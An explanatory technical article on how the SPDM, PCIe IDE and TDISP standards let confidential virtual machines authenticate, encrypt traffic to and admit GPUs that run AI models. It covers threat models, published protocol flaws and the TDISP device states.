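# SPDM, PCIe IDE and TDISP: Device Security Standards for Confidential AI Accelerators

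## Why a confidential virtual machine does not trust its GPU

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that keep data secret while a computer is working on it, even from the people who own and run the computer. The first products protected little more than the main processor and its memory. SPDM, IDE and TDISP are industry standards that extend this protection to devices such as GPUs and network cards. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets a device prove its identity and report its firmware. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the packets on PCI Express (PCIe), the link between these devices and the processor. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a protected virtual machine admits a device and later releases it.

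A company that runs its own language model on a GPU server rented from a cloud provider may want to hide two kinds of data from that provider. One is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and the other is customers' prompts, which may contain medical records or unpublished source code. Disk encryption protects this data in storage and network encryption protects it on the way to the server, but it must be decrypted before the chips can process it. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor, which is the provider's program that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, can read every virtual machine's memory.

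*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the commercial case for closing this gap, citing privacy law (the GDPR in Europe, HIPAA for health data in the United States) and the value of the models that AI data centers now hold. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in these concerns. The concern about model weights is still valid, because weights are a file and an owner cannot recall a copy.

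### Private memory, and why devices stay out of it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine that runs as a TEE. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CVM does not trust the "host", which is the operator and its software, including the hypervisor. Here, a CVM trusts a component if that component could leak or corrupt the CVM's data by misbehaving, so it should trust as few components as possible.

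The customer is usually far from the server and relies on attestation, which is signed evidence that lets another party check what hardware and firmware is running. A careful customer would withhold the key to its encrypted weights until the evidence has been verified.

A CVM has private and shared memory. Private memory holds the code and secrets, and the processor encrypts it with a key unique to that CVM. The host can access shared memory, because the CVM needs to exchange data with the outside. In SEV-SNP, a system-wide table records the owner of every page of memory, and the hardware checks this table when it translates an address (AMD, 2023).

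With direct memory access (DMA), a device reads or writes main memory without going through the processor's cores, so a GPU can load gigabytes of weights without occupying the cores. The processor controls the device through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), reading and writing addresses that belong to the device. On a conventional server, the host decides which memory a device's DMA may access and where the device's registers appear among the virtual machine's addresses.

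If any device could reach private memory, the host could program one to fetch the weights, and the processor's protection would be of little use. SEV-SNP therefore treats every device access as if host software had made it, and confines the device to shared memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, TDX has the same restriction. Neither makes an exception for a genuine, correctly functioning GPU, because without additional mechanisms the processor cannot distinguish it from a device impersonating one.

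### The attackers

The hypervisor is the most capable adversary because it assigns the devices. A malicious hypervisor can read everything in shared memory. It can also map the GPU's registers into the CVM out of order or with gaps, or put a different device behind the addresses, all of which AMD lists as things a CVM must be able to detect. It can even change a device's configuration after the CVM has inspected the device. Another possible route of attack is the small management computer on the server's motherboard, which technicians use to update firmware and read device state remotely. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs block that computer's access to customer data and let it read little beyond the card's general health.

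The host could present the CVM with a software imitation of a GPU, a real GPU with altered firmware, or a real GPU with authentic but old firmware that has a known vulnerability. Encryption alone does not protect against any of these, because the CVM would be sending encrypted data to a device it should not trust. The CVM also needs proof of the device's identity, along with measurements, which are hashes or version numbers that describe the device's firmware and configuration.

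An attacker can also tap the PCIe link. Engineers routinely debug PCIe hardware with analyzers that sit between a card and its slot and record all traffic, and an attacker can buy the same equipment. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, attributes the new concern about such taps to the move to the cloud. Companies that ran their own data centers with their own staff could consider an intruder with oscilloscopes very unlikely, but cloud customers rent space in buildings that may be half the world away. The summary of IDE in PCI-SIG's *Specifications*, the public catalogue of the consortium behind PCIe, also covers attackers who modify, reorder or delete packets, or who reprogram a switch on the route.

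Other tenants of the same cloud are weaker attackers but more common. If two customers use one GPU in turn, the first customer's data must be erased before the second gets access. Customers may also use different slices of one GPU at the same time. Even activity statistics can leak information, so NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode.

The security guarantee does not cover two kinds of attack. Intel (2023), in a guide for device makers, notes that the TDISP security model does not require protection against denial of service. It could hardly require this, since the operator can always cut the power. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but covers "basic" ones, giving interposers on the PCIe and memory buses as an example. The boundary between the two is rather vague, and it matters more than usual here because a hostile operator has the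 hardware in its own building and can work on it for as long as it likes.

### How a bounce buffer works

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) can use a GPU without giving it access to private memory. The two exchange software-encrypted data through a bounce buffer, which is a region of shared memory. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the driver inside the CVM and the firmware inside the GPU use an SPDM session to agree on a secret key before transferring model weights.

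1. The driver takes the block from private memory and encrypts it with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces an authentication tag, a short code that exposes any later change to the data.
2. The driver places the ciphertext and the tag in shared memory. The host can see them there but cannot read the weights.
3. The GPU fetches them over PCIe by DMA.
4. The GPU checks the tag, decrypts the block and stores the plain weights in the protected part of its own memory.

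Results come back the same way in reverse. Each message also uses a new 96-bit initialization vector, so identical blocks never look identical on the wire. The two ends count these vectors independently, and the receiver decrypts with its own count rather than a number supplied by the sender. If an attacker resends a recorded message, the receiver's count has already advanced, so the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

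The bounce buffer therefore keeps the weights secret from both the hypervisor and a PCIe tap. The complaints about it are not about secrecy.

One drawback is that this approach works only with devices built to support it. Disks and network cards rarely pose this problem because, as AMD points out, software can encrypt a file before it goes to disk or a message before it goes to the network, and the device can carry the ciphertext without decrypting it. A GPU has to compute on the plain data, so it must hold a key and take part in the encryption, which requires suitable hardware in the GPU and a matching driver. A company with a new AI accelerator has to design its own equivalent, and its customers have to evaluate that design separately.

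The other complaint is that data can't move directly between private memory and the GPU. It has to pass through a buffer in shared memory, and the processor has to encrypt or decrypt all of it in software. This extra work also applies to transfers the programmer didn't request. NVIDIA's unified memory feature automatically moves pages between the processor and GPU as a program accesses them, and in confidential mode each of those pages goes through the buffer too. How much this slows an AI workload depends on how much data it moves.

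### Letting the device in

Under the standards, the CVM instead checks the device and, if it passes, lets it use private memory directly, while hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. TEE-I/O, the general name for this kind of support, divides the work among a few components with similar abbreviations.

The TEE security manager (TSM) is the trusted component on the processor side that runs the protocols for the CVM. In AMD's design, it is firmware on a separate security processor within the chip. Intel allows the TSM to be inside or outside the CVM, provided the CVM trusts it. The device security manager (DSM) is the TSM's counterpart in the device. It responds to the TSM's requests and prevents changes to the device's configuration once the TSM has locked it. The two communicate over SPDM and use that channel to set up the IDE keys.

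A CVM receives a TEE device interface (TDI), which can be a whole device or part of one. Many server devices can present themselves as several virtual devices. In the arrangement that AMD calls natural, the host's driver keeps control of the physical device, and each CVM gets a virtual device as its TDI. The hypervisor still manages resources, attaching TDIs to virtual machines and removing them at any time, but the CVM decides whether to accept a TDI.

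In Intel's account, a CVM trusts only the TSM and the processor before it accepts a device. Afterwards it also trusts the device's DSM, which manages the entire device, even if the CVM has accepted only one slice of it. With a bounce buffer, the customer already trusts the GPU with the data sent through it, including unencrypted model weights. A GPU with bad firmware can leak that data, but it cannot read the rest of the CVM's memory. Once the CVM has admitted the GPU under TDISP, the GPU can reach any private memory that the CVM has opened to it. This direct access is faster, but its safety depends on the quality of the device's firmware and on how carefully the customer checks the evidence about it.

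### Where the standards came from

DMTF, a not-for-profit association that writes standards for managing computer systems, owns SPDM. PCI-SIG, a consortium of about 1,000 companies, owns the PCIe specifications, including IDE and TDISP. The release dates below come from the version history of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, and the additions come from DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025).

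| SPDM version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22 December 2019 | Device authentication and measurements |
| 1.1 | 17 August 2020 | Encrypted sessions, authentication in both directions |
| 1.2 | 21 December 2021 | Installation of certificates, large messages in pieces |
| 1.3 | 28 June 2023 | Event notices, multiple keys, more kinds of measurement |
| 1.4 | 25 May 2025 | Algorithms meant to resist quantum computers |

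Older versions of SPDM remain in use, and DMTF issued corrected editions of 1.2 and 1.3 as late as 8 December 2025. SPDM is designed to be independent of PCIe. When DMTF (2025) announced the quantum-resistant algorithms, its partners were PCI-SIG, the CXL Consortium (which standardizes a related processor link), the storage groups NVM Express and SNIA, and the Trusted Computing Group. DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted the SPDM specifications.

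PCI-SIG usually amends PCIe through engineering change notices, which it later incorporates into a revision of the main specification. The first relevant notice, approved on 12 March 2020, defined Data Object Exchange, a mailbox through which software can pass messages to a device. Another, Component Measurement and Authentication, adapted SPDM to PCIe. IDE followed, and PCI-SIG reworked its key management before the final version to conform to DMTF's rules for encrypted SPDM messages.

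Solomon dates IDE to late 2021, but PCI-SIG's catalogue lists both an original notice and a Revision A, and his date probably belongs to the revision. The catalogue runs from newest to oldest, with the original not far above a document dated September 2020 and the revision next to PCIe 6.0. Sources agree more closely on the date of TDISP. AMD, which helped develop it with PCI-SIG and other companies, dates the notice to 2022, and Solomon described it in January 2023 as recent, after almost two years of work.

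According to the reference list of *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, a tool for testing devices against Intel's platform, PCIe 6.0 incorporated IDE, 6.1 TDISP, and 6.2 a revised version of the SPDM adaptation. PCI-SIG released PCIe 7.0 to its members on 11 June 2025 (Converge Digest, *PCI-SIG Finalizes PCIe 7.0 Specification at 128.0 GT/s*, 2025). Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, a set of patches for the Linux kernel, cites TDISP as a chapter of PCIe 7.0. PCI-SIG introduced both IDE and TDISP as options, and including them in the main specification does not make them compulsory, so a PCIe 6.1 label on a GPU is no evidence that a CVM can admit it.

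CERT/CC, a clearinghouse for reports of security flaws, has described three weaknesses in IDE that can lead a receiver to accept stale or incorrect data. PCI-SIG has drafted a correction for PCIe 6.5 and 7.1.

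## How SPDM identifies a device and IDE encrypts its link

In an SPDM exchange, a requester sends requests and a responder answers them. When a CVM is to use a GPU, the TSM is the requester and the GPU's DSM is the responder. The host carries their messages, so the protocol has to work even if the host reads or changes the messages.

### The SPDM exchange, step by step

The exchange opens with three pairs of messages. In the first, the TSM asks which SPDM versions the GPU supports and picks the highest that both share. In the second, the two sides compare capabilities, such as whether they can handle certificates. In the third, the TSM lists the cryptographic algorithms it supports and the GPU picks one for each purpose. These messages are not yet authenticated, so the host could answer in the GPU's place or delete the strong algorithms from the list. Each side therefore keeps a transcript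 of every message, and the GPU's signature in a later step covers that transcript. If the host altered a message, the two transcripts differ and the signature check fails. Cremers, Dax and Naska note in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* that the standard does not specify how to choose among the algorithms, so a careless implementer could end up with a weak one even without an attack.

The TSM next fetches the GPU's certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. The root authority signs the next certificate in the chain, the holder of that certificate signs the one after it, and so on down to the GPU's own. A device has up to eight slots for chains, and only a trusted environment such as the factory should fill slot 0. A valid chain proves that the manufacturer certified some GPU, but not that this GPU is the one answering, because certificates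 are public and the host could copy a chain from any genuine card.

To close that gap, the TSM sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used only once, and the GPU signs the nonce and the transcript with its private key. A recorded answer would contain the wrong nonce, so a correct signature proves that the holder of the certified key answered just now. Because the signature also covers the transcript, it proves that nobody altered the negotiation.

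The TSM can then request measurements, sending another nonce so that the host cannot substitute an old report. The GPU signs its reply if the two sides agreed on signatures. SPDM also allows unsigned measurements, which prove nothing if the host is hostile. de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, explain that SPDM discourages requesting measurements before the challenge, because the request clears the transcript that the challenge relies on. They built an emulated computer whose boot firmware checks every PCIe and USB device this way. On average, the checks increased the firmware's instruction count by 13% and its processor cycles by 8%.

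In SPDM, comparing the measurements with expected values is optional, but the measurements are of little use without that comparison. A certificate identifies a chip, and the chip keeps its identity when its firmware changes. Suppose the host installs authentic but old firmware with a known vulnerability. The GPU still has a valid certificate and passes the challenge, and its signed measurements correctly report the old firmware, but SPDM does not mark that firmware as unsafe. The customer needs reference values, which are the measurements of firmware versions that the manufacturer still considers acceptable, and someone has to update the list when researchers find new flaws. Even a match only shows that the GPU reports an approved version, which may have undiscovered flaws, and the report's accuracy depends on the part of the GPU that takes the measurements.

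With the challenge alone, the host could forward it to a real GPU and take over the conversation afterwards. The key exchange prevents this. In the usual Diffie-Hellman method, the TSM picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, and the GPU picks *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup>. Both can compute *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two public values cannot. The GPU signs the transcript, which includes both values, so the host cannot replace either with its own. The two sides then confirm that they hold the same keys by exchanging authentication codes computed over the transcript. Together, the signature and codes prove that the device named in the certificate is at the other end of the encrypted channel. Because the key exchange includes its own signature, the TSM may skip the separate challenge. By default only the GPU proves its identity, and the TSM does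 so only if the GPU explicitly requests it.

Both sides now derive session keys and use them to encrypt and authenticate every later message. In a long session they replace the keys regularly, computing each new secret from the previous one with a one-way function and deleting the old keys.

### How PCIe carries the messages

On PCIe, SPDM messages pass through the Data Object Exchange (DOE) mailbox, a few registers in the device's configuration space, which software uses to identify and set up the device. Software writes a message into one register, 32 bits at a time, and sets a "go" bit. When the device signals that its reply is ready, software reads it from another register. A header gives each message's type and length, and PCIe has separate types for plain SPDM messages and for those inside a secure session. The host controls the configuration space, so it can read the opening negotiation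 and the certificates, which contain no secrets, but it handles only ciphertext once the secure session starts.

Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) adds PCIe-specific rules to SPDM. It narrows the list of algorithms so that devices and processors from different companies can work together. It also requires the device's certificate to include PCIe details such as the vendor and device numbers, which software can compare with those in the configuration space. A valid certificate for a network card therefore can't pass as one for a GPU, even if the same company made both.

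### A flaw that separate proofs missed

SPDM borrows heavily from TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. The designers of TLS 1.3 invited researchers to look for flaws before the design was finished, but for SPDM, Cremers and his co-authors found only a three-page discussion of threats. They could not reuse the proofs for TLS because SPDM allows more complicated sequences of messages and handles its transcripts differently.

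Cremers and colleagues modelled SPDM 1.2.1 in Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof that a protocol has a security property or an attack that violates it. The modelled attacker can read, delete and insert messages but cannot break the cryptography. The whole protocol was too large to analyze at once, so they split it into four models. One covered device attestation, and the others covered the three ways to start a session: with certificates, with public keys that the two sides already hold, or with a secret key that the manufacturer has installed in both. Tamarin proved the main properties of each model, including the secrecy of the session keys.

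In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) later combined everything into one model with 71 rules, up from between 22 and 41 in the earlier models. They expected the combination to be secure, but Tamarin found an attack. In the mode with a pre-installed secret key, a requester proves its identity by showing that it can compute keys derived from that secret. In certificate mode, anyone can start an exchange and compute the session's keys. An attacker could start in certificate mode and finish with the closing message of the secret-key mode. The responder did not check that the modes matched, so it accepted keys from the anonymous exchange as proof that the attacker knew the secret.

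The attack also worked on DMTF's *libspdm*, the reference code that many SPDM products use or follow, and DMTF rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. In a small fix, the responder now records the mode in which a session began and rejects a closing message from any other mode. DMTF changed the standard and the code, and Tamarin then proved the corrected model secure in all three modes, including the integrity of measurements.

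For a CVM, the flaw was less serious than its score suggests. It let an attacker impersonate a requester to a device that supported pre-installed secret keys, but it did not let a fake GPU deceive a TSM that checks certificates. Cremers and colleagues' warning about vendor-defined messages is more relevant here. SPDM lets vendors define their own messages without specifying them closely, and a badly designed one can undo most of the protocol's guarantees. PCI-SIG uses this mechanism to carry the IDE and TDISP messages, and the paper's model does not include those messages. The proofs also assume perfect cryptography and do not rule out programming errors in a particular GPU.

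### What SPDM 1.4 adds

SPDM 1.4, the current version, prepares the protocol for quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could recover *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> from a recorded key exchange. An attacker who taps a PCIe link today could store the SPDM session and the IDE traffic, then extract the IDE keys years later and decrypt the traffic. Any medical records in it would probably still be valuable, even if model weights no longer were.

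SPDM 1.4 therefore supports ML-KEM, a replacement for Diffie-Hellman, and two new signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. With ML-KEM, the TSM generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the GPU. The GPU uses it to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext, then returns the ciphertext. Only the TSM's private key can recover the secret from it. The rest of the handshake stays the same. According to DMTF, the two sides cannot combine an old and a new algorithm for the same purpose, so a session that uses ML-KEM has no second key exchange to protect it if someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM. Version 1.4 also gives each signature algorithm its own bank of eight certificate slots, so a device can keep its old certificates when it gets new ones.

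Adoption will take time. By June 2026 the reference code supported the new algorithms but not all of the new messages. ISO and IEC adopted version 1.3.1 as an international standard (DMTF, 2026), and that version has none of the quantum-resistant algorithms.

### IDE keys and streams

SPDM protects short control messages, and IDE protects the bulk traffic. An encrypted connection between two PCIe ports is called a stream. Williams, in *PCI/IDE*, divides the setup into two jobs: configuring the stream in the registers of both ports, and loading the keys. The TSM sends the GPU's keys over the SPDM session, using four requests:

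- **QUERY** asks for details of the GPU's port and its IDE registers, so that the TSM can check how the host has configured them.
- **KEY_PROG** delivers a 256-bit key and a starting value for a counter.
- **K_SET_GO** tells the port to start using a set of keys. The TSM starts the receivers before the senders, so that no encrypted packet arrives too early.
- **K_SET_STOP** tells the port to stop using the set.

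PCIe packets are called transaction layer packets (TLPs). IDE sorts them into three groups, roughly writes, read requests and their replies. Each group has its own counter in each direction, so the TSM sends six KEY_PROG messages for one stream. A port can hold two sets of keys per stream, so the TSM can load a new set while the old one is in use.

Like the bounce buffer, IDE uses AES-GCM. The sender uses the key *K* and the current counter value *n* to generate a string of pseudorandom bits, *S*(*K*, *n*), and computes the ciphertext as *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *n*), where *P* is the data and ⊕ flips each bit of *P* for which *S* has a 1. The counter must never repeat under the same key. If it did, an eavesdropper could compute *C*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *C*<sub>2</sub> = *P*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *P*<sub>2</sub> from the two ciphertexts, which shows where the two pieces of data differ.

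IDE encrypts the data in a packet but leaves most of the header readable, including the packet's type, length and destination address. An optional feature hides part of the address. The authentication tag also covers the header, so an attacker cannot change it undetected. However, an attacker who taps the link can still see when the GPU is busy, how much data it moves and roughly where the data goes.

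The header stays readable so that switches can route packets. Large GPU servers often use switches to connect several devices to one processor port. A link stream protects the traffic between two neighbouring ports. With link streams, a switch between the processor and the GPU has to decrypt each packet and encrypt it again for the next link, so the CVM would have to trust the switch. A selective stream runs from the processor's port to the GPU's port, and only those two ports hold the keys, so a switch between them can't read the data. It is called selective because registers determine which addresses and devices it covers.

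### A write packet, altered and then replayed

Suppose the GPU writes a result to address 5000 in the CVM's memory, and both ends' write counters are at 41. The GPU encrypts the result with counter value 41, computes a tag over the header and the ciphertext, and sends the packet through a switch that an attacker controls.

The attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext. Encryption alone would not prevent this, since the decrypted data would have the same bit flipped. The processor's port computes a tag for the packet it received and rejects the packet because the tag differs from the one the GPU sent. The check also fails if the attacker changes the address from 5000 to 6000. After either failure, the port stops accepting traffic on that stream until the TSM sets it up again. An attacker can thus interrupt the connection at will, which the security model permits.

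The attacker could also copy the packet and let the original through. The processor's port accepts the original and advances its counter to 42. When the attacker sends the copy, the port checks it with 42 and rejects it, just as a GPU rejects a message replayed through a bounce buffer. If the attacker deletes a packet instead, the next one arrives with a tag for 42 while the port is still at 41, so the check fails. Ordinary transmission errors do not cause these failures, because PCIe detects them and resends the packets at a lower layer, before IDE checks the packets.

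### Three flaws in the IDE specification

The counter proves that a packet is genuine and in the right place within its own group. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three cases, all found by Intel employees, in which this is not enough, even though none of them breaks AES-GCM.

**Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612)** arises because the specification lacked a check at the receiver that would catch every forbidden change in packet order. PCIe forbids some kinds of overtaking because a program notified too early that a result is ready will read old data from memory. Each group has its own counter, so the counters alone cannot show whether a reply overtook a write that should have arrived first.

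**Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613)** concerns late replies to read requests. Each request has a number, which its reply repeats. If no reply comes in time, the requester gives up and may reuse the number. It may then match a late reply to a newer request with the same number, and the data may reach the wrong security context, such as another CVM. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes the flaw to insufficient guidance on reusing these numbers.

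**Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614)** can occur when a device moves from one CVM to another while writes from the first assignment are still in transit. If the system does not properly clear these writes and change the keys, the receiver may process the old writes as part of the new assignment.

Intel (2025) lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores as affected, including the 6700P-B and 6500P-B series. AMD says its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected. NVIDIA told CERT/CC that its products are not. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* reported that the status of more than a dozen companies, including Arm and Google, was unknown. Manufacturers can also apply PCI-SIG's draft correction, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", to PCIe 5 systems. Customers depend on their suppliers for firmware updates, and CERT/CC warns that operating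 systems and applications may not detect these errors.

Published severity scores range from 1.8 to 6.5 on the ten-point CVSS scale, partly because they use different versions of CVSS. Intel's score and that of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, differ mostly because the two make different assumptions about the attacker. CISA's score appears in MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. The highest score comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), a page by Spain's cybersecurity institute that does not explain the score.

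| Source | Flaws | CVSS version | Score | Assumed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD | All three | 4.0 | 1.8 | Complex, needs high privileges |
| Intel | All three | 3.1 | 3.0 | Complex, needs high privileges |
| CISA | CVE-2025-9612 | 3.1 | 5.1 | Simple, needs no privileges |
| INCIBE | CVE-2025-9614 | 3.x | 6.5 | Not given |

Intel and CISA agree that the possible damage to secrecy and integrity is low. Intel's score is lower than CISA's because it assumes that the attacker already has high privileges on the machine. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary server, whose owner trusts the administrator. But a CVM is meant to protect against an administrator who already has those privileges, so that part of the score has little relevance to its users. The complexity of the attack is a better reason for a low score. CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-9612 as of 11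 December 2025.

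## How TDISP admits a device to a confidential virtual machine

SPDM lets a CVM establish that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, and IDE keeps the packets between the GPU and processor secret and intact. But the host still configures the GPU and can use that control to expose the CVM's data. After a CVM has checked its GPU and begun sending it prompts, the host could change the address mappings so that the next prompt goes to a different card. It could also edit the table that decides where the GPU's DMA lands, so that the GPU writes its answers into memory the host can read. Neither change requires the host to forge a certificate or alter a packet, and the measurements that the CVM checked are still correct. *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security* (Makhija, 2025) includes unauthorized changes to the DMA tables among the threats that TDISP addresses.

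Under TDISP, the device locks its configuration before the CVM inspects it, and stops working if the configuration changes later. The lock comes first because, as AMD points out, the inspection is useless if the host can alter the configuration during it.

### Four states and the messages between them

The DSM keeps a separate state for each TDI, so one slice of a GPU can run a CVM's model while the host is still setting up another slice. The table shows what each state allows. "Protected area" means the device memory and registers that the CVM uses to handle secrets.

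| State | Purpose | Access to the protected area | DMA by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host configures the TDI freely | None, as no protected area exists yet | Ordinary DMA only |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The CVM inspects the frozen configuration | Rejected | None |
| RUN | The CVM uses the device | Trusted packets only | Trusted packets only |
| ERROR | The DSM has detected a security problem | Rejected | None |

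An ordinary virtual machine can use a TDI in CONFIG_UNLOCKED indefinitely. A CVM can also start with the TDI in this state, treating the GPU as untrusted, and later request that the host bind it securely.

The TSM composes every TDISP request, and the DSM responds. These messages travel inside the SPDM session that carried the IDE keys, so the host can delay or drop them but cannot read or forge them. The host prompts the TSM to lock a TDI, the CVM prompts it to start one, and either can prompt it to stop one.

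The TSM first queries the device for the TDISP version and features it supports. The replies include the number of address bits the device handles, which must be at least as many as the processor uses. A device that ignored the top bits of an address would treat two different locations as the same one, which an attacker could exploit. Intel's TSM rejects any device that handles fewer than 52 bits.

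Once the host has finished configuring the TDI, the TSM sends LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST, which specifies the IDE stream that the TDI must use. The DSM checks that the TDI meets the security requirements, discards requests left over from before the lock and starts monitoring settings such as the base address registers, which determine where the device's memory and registers appear, and the requester ID, the number that identifies a packet's sender. The DSM either makes each monitored setting read-only or treats any change to it as an error.

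The DSM's reply contains a random 256-bit nonce that the later start request must repeat, which ties the start to one particular lock. Suppose the CVM approves a configuration, but before its start request arrives, the TDI drops out of the locked state, and the host reconfigures it and gets the TSM to lock it again. The second lock produces a new nonce. The start request still carries the old one, so the DSM refuses it with a TDISP_ERROR message, which Makhija lists as the response to a nonce mismatch. SPDM's replay protection would not stop this start request, because it is a genuine new message.

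START_INTERFACE_REQUEST moves the TDI from CONFIG_LOCKED to RUN. The DSM must refuse this request if the TDI is in CONFIG_UNLOCKED. STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST returns the TDI to CONFIG_UNLOCKED from any other state, but the DSM must first finish or flush the TDI's remaining traffic and erase the CVM's data. The host can have a TDI stopped without the CVM's consent, which it must be able to do if the CVM has crashed.

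The lock request can also forbid firmware updates while the TDI is locked or running. Data center operators would rather patch GPUs without interrupting work, and Intel's guide describes an optional type of update that needs no reset and preserves the SPDM session, the IDE stream and the TDISP state. After such an update, the measurements the CVM checked may describe firmware that the GPU no longer runs. The CVM can request new measurements and supply its own nonce, which the device signs along with them. This proves only that the measurements were fresh at the time of the request, so a CVM guarding against later updates would either request measurements repeatedly or require the lock to forbid updates.

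### What the CVM checks before accepting

While the TDI is locked, the CVM examines the certificate chain, the SPDM measurements and the interface report, which the TSM obtains with GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT. The measurements describe the device's firmware and settings, and the interface report describes how the host has set up this particular TDI.

The report states whether firmware updates are possible in the locked and running states, and which optional PCIe features are on. It also lists the TDI's address ranges. In the layout that Williams cites from PCIe 7.0, each entry gives the length of a range in 4-kilobyte pages. One of the flags that Williams defines for Linux marks a range that lies outside the protected area. A CVM should never put secrets in such a range, because the DSM is not required to protect them there, even if the CVM accesses the range with trusted packets.

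The host delivers all this evidence, so the CVM must verify that the host has not altered it. In the TDX Connect architecture specification (Intel, 2025), the TSM computes a SHA-384 hash of the device evidence and another of the interface report when it receives them. The CVM hashes the copies that the host gave it, and the TSM confirms that the hashes match. The host can cache the certificates and measurements for the next CVM, since this check would reveal any alteration.

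*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, describes the TSM as checking the evidence against security policies before passing it to the CVM for the final decision. These checks can be narrow. Intel's TSM checks for features that the platform cannot handle safely, but it does not check the field about firmware updates or the list of address ranges. The CVM must check both, because the TSM will not stop the CVM's software from mistakenly accepting every device with a valid certificate.

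When the CVM accepts the device, it also accepts the device's mappings. It compares the address ranges in the report with the host's mappings, which exposes any false mapping. On Intel's platform, the host's mappings stay inactive until the CVM accepts them. On AMD's, the CVM has each page of the TDI's address range marked as validated. If the hypervisor later changes a page's ownership entry, the page loses that mark and the CVM's next access to it causes an exception.

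### How hardware recognizes trusted traffic

All the TDIs on a device normally share one IDE stream, which may also carry packets for ordinary virtual machines. Successful decryption therefore proves that a packet came from the right port, but not that it belongs to a CVM. PCIe marks trusted traffic with the T bit in the prefix that IDE adds to each packet. IDE's authentication tag covers this bit, so a switch on the route cannot set it without being detected.

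When the CVM reads or writes the protected area by MMIO, the processor sets the T bit. The device accepts the packet only if all of these conditions hold:

- The TDI is in RUN.
- The T bit is set.
- The packet arrived on the IDE stream named in the lock request.
- The address lies within the range assigned to that stream.

If the host tries to read the same address, the processor sends the packet without the T bit and the device rejects it.

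In the other direction, the GPU sets the T bit on its DMA requests while in RUN. The processor's IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) translates the addresses in DMA requests and decides whether to allow them. Intel's IOMMU has two sets of translation tables. The host manages the set for packets without the T bit, and those packets cannot reach private memory. Only the TSM can write to the set for packets with the T bit. Once the CVM has accepted the GPU, this second set leads to the same page tables that the processor's cores use for that CVM, so the host cannot give the GPU a different view of memory.

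AMD instead adds a table that the hypervisor cannot write to. The table is indexed by requester ID and records which CVM owns each TDI. When a TDI requests a page, the IOMMU looks up the page's owner and applies the same rule as it would if the TDI's CVM had made the request. A GPU assigned to one CVM therefore cannot read another CVM's private memory, even if it requests the correct address.

An IOMMU also caches recent translations. If the host took a page from a CVM and reassigned it, an old cached entry could still let the GPU write to that page. Intel's TSM therefore requires the host to clear the relevant entries before it removes a private page or detaches a TDI. The TSM also stops the host from blocking private pages while a TDI is attached. PCIe writes get no reply, so the GPU could not detect that a write to a blocked page had been lost, and the CVM might read old data instead of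 the GPU's result.

The T bit records where a packet came from, but no corresponding bit indicates to the device whether the target memory is private or shared. Intel's guide warns against storing private and shared data in one device cache unless the cache labels each entry. Interrupts, which a device sends to report that it has finished a job, are untrusted by default. The host could fake or suppress one, so the GPU's driver should confirm the result in another way.

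### A GPU is accepted, started and then tampered with

Suppose a customer's CVM needs a GPU to run a language model. The addresses below are invented.

1. The host asks the TSM to open an SPDM session with the GPU and set up an IDE stream.
2. The host writes 80,000 into a base address register, placing the GPU's protected area there, and asks the TSM to lock the TDI. The DSM freezes the settings and returns a nonce.
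3. The host passes the certificates, measurements and interface report to the CVM, which verifies the hashes with the TSM. The CVM finds the firmware on its list of approved versions and the address ranges in order.
4. The CVM accepts the MMIO and DMA mappings and asks for a start. The TSM sends the start request with the nonce, and the DSM moves the TDI to RUN.
5. The GPU fetches the model's weights straight from private memory and begins to answer prompts.
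6. The host changes the base address register from 80,000 to 90,000.

The host's write reaches the GPU because TDISP does not require protection for access to configuration space. The DSM detects the change and moves the TDI to ERROR. The GPU must then stop its DMA, reject replies to its outstanding read requests, and refuse all access to the protected area. The TDI can return to RUN only by passing through CONFIG_UNLOCKED and beginning again, even if the register is changed back to 80,000.

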